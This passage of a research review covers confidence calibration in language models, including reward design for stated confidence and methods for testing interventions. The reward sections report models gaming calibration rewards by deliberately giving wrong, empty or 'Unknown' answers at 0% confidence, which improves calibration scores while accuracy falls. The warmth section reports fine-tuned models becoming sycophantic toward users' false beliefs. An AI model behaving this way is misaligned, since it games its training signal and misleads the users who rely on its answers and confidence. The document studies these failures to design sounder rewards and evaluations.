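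Their comparison of the model before and after post-training gives another reason not to treat tone as a measure of confidence. Post-training made the model's activations more "reflective" and "gloomy" and less "enthusiastic" and "exuberant", on both neutral and difficult prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure Claude's token probabilities, but in the open models compared earlier, post-training usually made these more overconfident. If the same is true of Claude, its probabilities became more extreme while its tone became more subdued.

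The emotion vectors could also affect confidence indirectly. In transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, the "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors were active when the model repeatedly checked its answers. Yoon and colleagues attributed the better calibration of reasoning models to this kind of rechecking. Steering a model toward calm might therefore cut this checking short and make its stated confidence less accurate, although nobody seems to have tested this.

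### Training models to be warm

The best evidence that a change of tone increases errors comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned four open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten responses, using supervised learning.

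The warm models made more errors on all four sets of test questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and prompts.

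The size of the increase depended on what else the user had written:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning in general did not explain the effect. Using a system prompt to instruct a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

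Except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU, the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and grade-school maths, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also often avoid contradicting others, and that a model trained to imitate the warmth learns to avoid contradiction too. The larger effects when users expressed sadness or false beliefs fit this explanation.

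They did not measure confidence, so the effect on calibration depends on how confidence changed. If an original model was right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, the gap was 10 points. With 7.4 points more errors, the gap would grow to 17.4 points if confidence stayed the same, and would remain at 10 only if confidence also fell by 7.4 points. Nothing obvious in the training would have lowered confidence, since GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the exact meaning of each response, including any hedges. Calibration therefore seems likely to have worsened, though it could have improved if a model was originally underconfident.

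If a warm model's confidence did not depend on the user's mood, correcting it to match accuracy on neutral questions would still leave it too high for sad users. The warm models' extra errors rose from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness, so the corrected confidence would be about 4.5 points too high, plus or minus any change that sadness caused in the original model's error rate. Calibration on MMLU might look unchanged, because the warm models' accuracy there mostly stayed the same.

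## Rewarding the model for accurate confidence

In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, correctness-reward RL left Qwen2.5-7B stating about 100% confidence in every answer. Their remedy was to change the reward. They had the model write its confidence $c$ after each answer and paid it

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score of that single answer.

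Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that says 70% earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the answer is right and −0.7² = −0.49 if it is wrong, which averages 0.49. A model that says 100% earns 1 or −1, which averages only 0.40. The ordinary reward would pay both models 0.70. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The expected reward is largest at $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both points, which means that the best possible model under this reward gives up no accuracy to be well calibrated.

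### Why the penalty needs a limit

A model can make its confidence perfectly accurate by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%. Under the combined reward this earns nothing, while an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p^2$ on average, so answering wrongly on purpose never earns more. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the calibration term alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its ECE was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

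If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, the model can score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence. A right answer at confidence $c$ then scores $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one scores $\ln(1-c)$, so the deliberate wrong answer scores 0. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success scores −0.19 on average, and the average stays below 0 until the chance of success reaches 65%. A bigger bonus for right answers would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The squared penalty is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to keep a deliberate wrong answer from scoring higher than an honest attempt.

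Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right, while the squared penalty gave an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where the prompt did not suggest answering "−1", the logarithmic penalty worked well, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

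### Better calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

With the squared penalty, Qwen2.5-7B reached an ECE of 0.03 and 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after ordinary RL. Its AUROC was 0.69, so the training had not simply lowered every rating by the same amount. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a constant forecast at the model's accuracy, so the ratings were only somewhat informative.

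On six other sets of questions, accuracy was 56.2% and ECE was 0.21, which is less than half the ECE after ordinary RL but still a large error. The model's confidence ratings were also inconsistent on these questions. When it gave several different answers to the same question, its confidence in them should have totaled no more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions.

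Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, rather than from the short analysis of its own uncertainty that the model wrote before each rating. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. The same kind of analysis had helped the model trained with ordinary RL only a little.

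### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict the one above. They compare two gradients, the directions in which training would change the model's parameters to improve accuracy and to improve calibration. For one question, the inner product of the two is

$$\langle \nabla_{\text{acc}}, \nabla_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -k\,\text{Cov}(y, c)$$

where $k$ is positive if the model is overconfident. The covariance is positive if right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The inner product is then negative, which means that a small step toward better calibration reduces accuracy.

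For example, suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem come with 95% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half come with 85% confidence and are right 40% of the time. The model could lower its average confidence by writing more of the less confident attempts, but this would also lower its accuracy.

Both proofs can hold because Damani and colleagues describe the best possible model, which would keep the better attempts and rate them at 60%, while Ma and colleagues describe a single training step from an overconfident starting point. Training could lower the model's accuracy along the way and stop before the model recovers it.

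However, the conflict proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although accuracy changes along with the model. If the model in the example wrote only the less confident attempts, its average confidence would fall from 90% to 85% and its accuracy from 50% to 40%, so it would become more overconfident. The proof also doesn't describe the squared penalty very well. At a stated confidence of 90%, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, which pushes an overconfident model toward right answers.

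The reward could still slow learning in two ways. A model that reports its true success rate $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so raising that rate on a hard problem from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. The reward also gives the whole response a single score. If two attempts are wrong, one at 20% confidence and one at 90%, they lose 0.04 and 0.81, so training favours the reasoning in the first although it was no more correct.

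Measurements of the cost disagree. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested the reward on three models, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* has results for a fourth team's training of Qwen3-8B. These are the accuracies on questions similar to the training data:

| Source | Model and questions | Ordinary RL | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
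| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, maths | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% |
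| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% |

In the study by Ma and colleagues, the loss of accuracy from the calibration reward depends on what the ordinary model was asked to do. That model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, as the model trained with the calibration reward always did. When both models stated their confidence, the one trained with the calibration reward scored 0.9 points lower. It did better on three of the five benchmarks and worse on the two small AIME sets. Its largest loss, from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, amounts to about two problems. The evidence from programming is clearer, because accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks, by five points on one of them.

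Lee and Lee's Llama model lost the most accuracy of any model in the table, yet on unfamiliar questions it was slightly more accurate with the calibration reward than with ordinary RL (42.1% against 40.5%). Some models do lose accuracy when trained for calibration, but the loss can be reduced. Lee and Lee recovered more than half of the Llama model's loss by having it rate its reasoning separately and penalizing confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

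### Separate rewards for the reasoning and the rating

Ma and colleagues propose keeping the two goals apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get the ordinary 1-or-0 reward. The tokens after it get

$$-\,|c - t|, \qquad t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar y + \tfrac{1}{2}\,y$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of the group's attempts that were right. If two of eight attempts succeed, the target $t$ is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six. The model should therefore be less confident on hard problems, and less confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

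With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 on the five maths benchmarks, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 with the single combined reward. When Ma and colleagues kept the new target but merged the two rewards again, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which suggests that the separation itself helped. The separation cannot be complete, because both rewards still update the same parameters.

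The absolute gap is questionable because it does not generally reward honest ratings, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time but cannot tell which attempts are right. The mixed target is then 0.85 for correct attempts and 0.35 for incorrect ones. The median target minimizes the average absolute gap, so the model does best by always stating 85%. With a squared gap, it would do best by stating the mean, 70%. In practice, the mixed target still had a better ECE (0.128) than a target based only on the group's success rate (0.209), which does not have this bias.

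Separation has not always helped, either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that separate rewards gave Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 64.7%, slightly below the 65.3% from the combined reward. Damani and colleagues tried another form of separation. They took a model that had finished ordinary RL and trained only its uncertainty analysis and rating. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was good at 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, the same as for a constant forecast. The ratings had become like those of Model C. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model was a poor starting point because ordinary RL had narrowed its outputs.

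### Starting from a few high ratings

Models commonly seem to use a narrow range of confidence ratings at first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, reports that before any calibration training, most of the ratings from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B fell on a few high values. Fewer than 5% of their responses had a rating below 50%, and the ratings of wrong answers were clustered in the same way.

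RL can only reinforce ratings that the model actually writes. If the model writes rating $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient on that rating's output score $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for that rating and $J$ is the average over all ratings. Take a problem that the model has a 20% chance of solving, and suppose it says 90% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 20% in the other. The honest rating earns much more, but its gradient is about 25 times smaller than it would be if the model used the two ratings equally often. In 92% of groups of eight attempts, the honest rating would not appear at all.

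When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, its ECE on the training questions fell, but its AUROC did not rise, and it kept using only a few different ratings for each question. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on one maths benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. RL still improved the model's average AUROC on the maths test sets, from 0.72 to 0.82. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model also ended up using the full range of ratings, including many between 40% and 80%.

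Tan and colleagues found that in some runs, Qwen2.5-3B got stuck at a confidence of about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one response it explained why its answer was certain and then rated its confidence 10, so it had probably treated the scale as 0 to 10. They discarded these runs and trained again.

The remedy in the September paper is a fine-tuning step before RL. The researchers drew 50 responses to each training question and replaced each stated confidence with a target, the average of the question's success rate and that response's outcome, which is the same mixture Ma and colleagues use. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers then selected the same number of responses for each target value. The model learned the confidence targets from all the selected responses but learned the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that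 it would not imitate mistakes.

They then ran RL from this new starting point. The table shows averages over eight maths sets and eight sets of other questions:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths / other | AUROC, maths / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 / 0.469 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.5% | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.80 / 0.61 |
| Combined reward | 65.3% | 0.145 / 0.312 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
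| Fine-tuning, then combined reward | 67.2% | 0.086 / 0.182 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
| Separate rewards | 64.7% | 0.122 / 0.324 | 0.78 / 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning, then separate rewards | 64.8% | 0.104 / 0.173 | 0.85 / 0.73 |

The imitation step improved ECE and AUROC on both familiar and unfamiliar questions for all five RL methods tested, without lowering average accuracy. Used alone, it lowered AUROC on unfamiliar questions, so RL still contributed something that imitation did not. Calibration on unfamiliar questions remained mediocre even when imitation and RL were combined.

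*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes reading a confidence score from the model through a differentiable function instead of relying on written ratings. Training can then adjust the score directly.

### Which details of the reward matter

Tan and colleagues compared 13 reward functions in July 2026, mainly on Qwen2.5-3B. They describe each by what it pays for a right answer, $f(c)$, and for a wrong one, $g(c)$, at a stated confidence $c$. They prove that a reward encourages both honest ratings and full effort if

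$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} < 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

Under the first condition, the best confidence for the model to state is its true chance of success. The second requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one, even when the stated confidence is close to zero. Damani and colleagues' reward meets the second condition because both answers earn 0 at 0% confidence. If the squared penalty counts double, a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so deliberate errors earn more on average whenever the chance of success is below 50%. A limited penalty can therefore still violate the second condition if its weight is too high.

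The table shows accuracy after training. The HotpotQA questions had two paragraphs removed at random, and the hard ones lacked both paragraphs needed for the answer.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Squared penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Squared penalty, doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
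| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

With the doubled penalty, the model often answered "Unknown" at 0% confidence, mostly on harder questions. On an easier set of maths problems, the same reward did almost no harm. The lightly weighted logarithmic penalty was safe because the model could not give a rating below about 0.5%, which limited the penalty.

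This kind of failure does not show up in calibration scores and can even improve them. Gemma 4 E2B got 29.8% of the HotpotQA questions right with the doubled penalty and 41.9% with the single one. Yet the doubled penalty gave a better AUROC (0.90 compared with 0.73) and a better Brier score (0.12 compared with 0.21), because when the model answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence, the answer is wrong but the confidence is perfectly accurate. Some developers might want the model to answer "Unknown" when the necessary paragraphs are missing, but they would also lose many answers that it could have got right.

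Among the rewards that meet both conditions, the choice matters less, except at the extremes. Some penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. With the reward that penalised overconfidence least, Gemma's average confidence was 39 points above its accuracy, while with the squared penalty it was 6 points below. The reward that penalised overconfidence most cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues suggest that this reward favours low-confidence responses early in training, and that because these are less often right, the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from. This resembles the conflict that Ma and colleagues describe, but with the squared penalty, accuracy on the same problems fell by only two points.

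## How to test an intervention for calibration damage

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, doubling the penalty for inaccurate confidence improved Gemma's Brier score and AUROC, but also taught the model to answer "Unknown" to questions it could have got right. No single score is enough to judge an intervention. A dependable test compares the same model before and after the intervention, on the same questions, using several confidence signals and some controls.

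### Choosing the questions and signals

The tester should fix the questions in advance and divide them into three sets: one for building or tuning the intervention, one for fitting any correction to the confidence scores, and one for the final comparison. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, chose their settings on separate data. Zhao and colleagues chose the best intervention strength on the test questions, which makes the intervention look better than it is.

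The final test set should include questions from subjects the intervention did not target. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with RL that rewarded correctness, ECE fell on familiar questions and rose on unfamiliar ones, so testing on only one kind would have given a misleading result. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also recommends testing general abilities, because tuning a model to refuse obscure questions can make it evasive about well-known facts.

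The test should include some questions with no right answer, like the maths problems with missing information that Song and colleagues wrote. Any definite answer to these is wrong. The tester should score them separately, because in a mixed set accuracy and ECE would depend on how many of them were included.

For each question, the tester records the answer, its token probability, the agreement among repeated samples and the stated confidence. The prompts, sampling settings and formula for computing confidence must stay the same before and after the intervention, because changing the formula alone can change the results. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divided the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all permitted answers. For Gemma 3 4B, this step alone raised the average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.538 to 0.748.

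Asking a model for one confidence signal can also change another. Kumaran and colleagues therefore measured token probabilities without offering an option to abstain, asked for stated confidence in a separate pass, and tested abstention in another run.

### Strengths and controls

Testing only one steering strength reveals little, because calibration can improve at one setting and worsen at the next. Nikas and colleagues set the strength as a percentage of the average size of the activations, from 0.1% to 200%, which makes settings comparable between layers and models. Ong and colleagues tested five strengths, evenly spaced within the widest range over which the text stayed coherent. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, since thousands of tests will produce some apparent effects by chance. They fitted a straight line across the strengths, which would miss a U-shaped curve like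 the one Zhao and colleagues found for ECE, so the results at each strength matter too. For training, the equivalent is to test checkpoints saved during the run.

Steering experiments also need a comparison with random vectors of the same size, because disturbing the network at all can have a substantial effect. *Steering the Language Axis* describes larger Qwen models that drifted toward English under random vectors. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 at twice the strength. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, but one random vector cannot show how much the effects of random vectors vary.

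Nikas and colleagues compared their steering vectors with 20 random directions. They built the vectors from pairs of ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites, and steering with them did not consistently improve calibration more than steering with the random directions did. A chosen vector that is no better than random will still have a larger effect than all 20 random directions about 5% of the time.

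When the intervention is training, the control is a second copy of the model trained for equally long on neutral data, or on the same data with a different objective. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. Nikas and colleagues tried a training method that discourages changes to activations outside their ambiguity directions. It improved calibration more than the same method did with random directions, which is better evidence for those directions than their steering results.

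### Comparing question by question

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question. If $d_i$ is the change in score on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average change over $n$ questions, the standard error of that average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Suppose a model gets 300 of 500 questions right before an intervention. Afterwards, 40 wrong answers have become right and 25 right ones have become wrong, so accuracy has risen by 3 points. The formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give 3.1. Even with the better method, the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

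Confidence intervals for changes in ECE and AUROC need a bootstrap because neither score is an average over questions. The tester draws $n$ questions at random with replacement, calculates the score on that draw before and after the intervention, and records the difference. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses 1,000 draws. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If several questions share a passage, the tester should draw whole passages instead of individual questions.

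This interval covers only the choice of questions. Training with a different random seed can change the result, so the test also needs repeated training runs. Judges are another source of error. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compares two models on 30 questions that a source text only partly answers. With one judge, the first model led by 0.10 (interval 0.01 to 0.19). With a stronger judge scoring the same responses, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.11 to 0.08).

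### When higher accuracy hides overconfidence

Suppose a model is 40% accurate and always states 90% confidence. After training it is 65% accurate and always states 95%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| – constant forecast at the model's accuracy | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| – reliability error | 0.25 | 0.09 |
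| – resolution | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 90% | 95% |

The training raised the model's confidence by five points, but confidence carried no information about which answers were right, before or after training. AUROC and resolution show this directly. The reliability error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did, which removed part of the overconfidence. Someone who looked only at ECE or the total Brier score would wrongly conclude that the training had improved the model's confidence.

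Ma and colleagues use positive calibration error to measure overconfidence alone. Here it equals ECE because both versions are overconfident on every question, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. It is more useful when a model is underconfident on some questions, because a fall in underconfidence can then offset a rise in overconfidence in ECE.

Mean confidence in wrong answers does show the rise, but the training also changed which answers were wrong, so it is better to look at questions the model missed both before and after training. If there were 30 of these, the model's confidence in its answers to them rose from 90% to 95% while it got none of them right. With real data, such a rise is not always a fault. A model whose chance of solving a problem has gone from 20% to 40% should be more confident even if it misses again. Repeated sampling can show whether the model's chance of solving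 the problem has risen.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a score that takes account of how people use the confidence. A user trusts an answer if its confidence is above a threshold $u$, which is higher for riskier tasks. The score is

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

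where each $N$ is a number of answers, and 1 is perfect. With a threshold of 50%, the user trusts every answer both times, and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.65. With a threshold of 92%, the user rejects everything before the training and trusts everything after it, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.14.

Xie and colleagues' results include a milder real case. After DPO, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 92.5% to 93.8% and its ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.047, but its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

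AUROC can also fall when a model has become no worse at judging its answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 30% to another 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.75. Training then teaches it to solve the 20 questions on which it gave 30%, and it now gives 90% to every answer. AUROC drops to 0.5 because the low-confidence errors are gone and the remaining errors have the same confidence as the right answers. To check for this, the tester can recalculate AUROC using only the questions the model got right both times or wrong both times. In this example, that gives 0.5 before and after training.

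### Temperature scaling as a repair and a diagnosis

With a temperature of $\tau$, temperature scaling turns the model's output scores $z$ into these probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A value of $\tau$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The tester chooses $\tau$ on the questions set aside for corrections and measures the result on the test questions.

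If ECE rises after an intervention but AUROC holds steady and a newly fitted $\tau$ brings ECE back down, the intervention rescaled the confidence scores without changing their ranking. If AUROC falls even on questions whose outcomes did not change, the signal has lost information that rescaling cannot restore. Another signal may still contain that information, so the tester should check each signal.

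A low ECE after rescaling does not by itself rule out damage. In the example above, the trained model always states 95%, and a temperature of about 4.8 turns this into 65%. ECE is then zero, but AUROC is still 0.5.

A failed recalibration also does not prove that information was lost. Temperature scaling can treat a stated percentage as the probability that an answer is right, but it only divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which never moves a percentage from above 50% to below. It therefore cannot correct Model B from the first section, whose "90%" answers were right 30% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts the log-odds up or down.

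Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, which is true with two options. With more options, scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, and so change AUROC. Suppose the probabilities are 55%, 15%, 15% and 15% on one question, and 50%, 48%, 1% and 1% on another. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 39% on the first question and 44% on the second, which reverses their order. The tester should therefore compare AUROC before any rescaling.

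Applying the old correction to the changed model shows what happens to users who don't know that the model has changed. Fitting a new correction shows how much of the damage users could repair. It also helps to fit $\tau$ separately for each subject. If the values differ widely, no single correction will work for a user whose questions come from many subjects.

### Bins, small samples and saturated ratings

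*V-ECE* (2026) explains that even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as errors. If such a model's confidence is always close to 70% and the tester uses ten equal-sized groups, the expected ECE is about 0.12 with 100 questions, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

ECE is biased upward in small samples, which can hide real damage. Suppose a model's confidence rises from 70% to 80% while its accuracy stays at 70%. With 100 questions, the measured ECE rises only from about 0.12 to 0.14, although the true value rises by 0.10. The Brier score does not have this bias because it does not group answers by confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that, in samples of 50 to 500 questions drawn from the same set, ECE varied much more between small samples than between large ones.

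How answers are grouped also matters. Xie and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each of ten groups, so no group is nearly empty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) increases the number of groups for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one group to the next. This method could produce different numbers of groups before and after an intervention, so a tester who uses it should also report results for a fixed grouping.

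Stated confidence is especially hard to test because models use so few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

With so few confidence values, a small change in the grouping can move many answers to a different group. Suppose half the answers have 90% confidence and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have 95% confidence and are right 85% of the time. The ECE is 0.025 if both values fall in one group and 0.075 if they fall in separate groups. Giving each distinct value its own group avoids the problem.

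Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than the usual one. On a measure of how much of the available information the ratings capture, where 1 is the maximum, GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 with the 0 to 20 scale and 0.92 with the usual one. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.89 and 0.82. When the scale started at 60, the models' ratings clustered even more tightly near the top. Whichever scale is chosen, both runs must use it.

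Token probabilities can saturate too. The tester should store them unrounded, because rounding 0.9991 and 0.9999 to 1.00 creates a tie and can lower AUROC. A simple check for saturation is to move a confidence threshold and see how many answers cross it. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the rate from 2% to 84%.

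### When steering changes the answer

If steering changes the answer from Lyon to Paris and confidence rises from 60% to 80%, the two percentages refer to different claims. The tester can avoid this by steering only after the model has answered, which isolates the effect on confidence but misses any effect on accuracy. Alternatively, the tester can let the answer change and also record the steered model's confidence in the original answer. Results can then be reported separately for questions where the answer stayed the same, though the model was probably more confident in those answers before steering.

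Averages can also hide opposite effects. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering can push some examples away from the intended behaviour. If confidence rises by ten points on half the questions and falls by ten on the rest, the average stays the same, but the ranking of questions by confidence may change completely.

A single number isn't enough to evaluate abstention. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the share of questions answered correctly against the share answered wrongly as the threshold for answering changes. An intervention that only makes the model more willing to answer moves it to a different point on the same curve. If the curve drops, the model gives fewer right answers for the same number of errors. The curve also shows how many right answers are lost when errors are reduced, which can be a lot even with a respectable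 AUROC. In Yona and colleagues' simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant giving up 52% of the right answers.

### Scoring hedged prose

Many answers express doubt only in words. Yona and colleagues describe a way to compare this wording with how well the model's repeated answers agree. They measure the model's confidence in a claim as the share of its repeated answers that do not contradict the claim.

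A second language model then estimates *decisiveness*, the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. *Faithfulness* is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. If four of ten repeated answers contradict "1961", confidence is 60%. "It was 1961" has a decisiveness of perhaps 95%, so its faithfulness is 0.65. If "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" has a decisiveness of 60%, its faithfulness is 1.

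A model with high agreement on most questions would score well just by never hedging. To prevent this, the cMFG measure groups answers by confidence and gives each group equal weight. Yona and colleagues report that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7, and that 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to confidence. A model that never hedges would score 0.5, but a model that gives every claim a decisiveness of 50% would score 0.75 if confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, even though its wording is also unrelated to confidence. An intervention could therefore raise cMFG by making the model hedge everything equally, so the tester should also check whether decisiveness is higher for claims with higher agreement.

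Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, adapted the method to long reasoning. They restarted the model from up to 20 points in its reasoning, sampled ten continuations from each and counted how many agreed with the original step. They also replaced the fixed confidence groups, many of which were empty or nearly empty, with equal-sized groups over the range of confidence the model used.

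How closely decisiveness tracked confidence depended heavily on the confidence signal. Across whole responses, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with sample agreement. Hedging could also change without a matching change in confidence. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples, Llama-3.1-8B's decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the token-based measure rose from 0.74 to 0.79. A tester who counted hedges would have concluded that the model had become less confident.

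A model can also be faithful without being calibrated, a distinction emphasised by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. If training raises sample agreement from 60% to 95% and removes the hedges to match, faithfulness stays perfect, but a model whose accuracy is still 60% is now badly overconfident. The tester therefore needs to compare decisiveness with accuracy as well.

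The judge should see only the wording, without knowing which version of the model wrote it. Gani and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.88 on short texts. But human readers also disagree. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" between 45 and 65 out of 100. A shift of a few points in decisiveness may therefore make no difference to readers.

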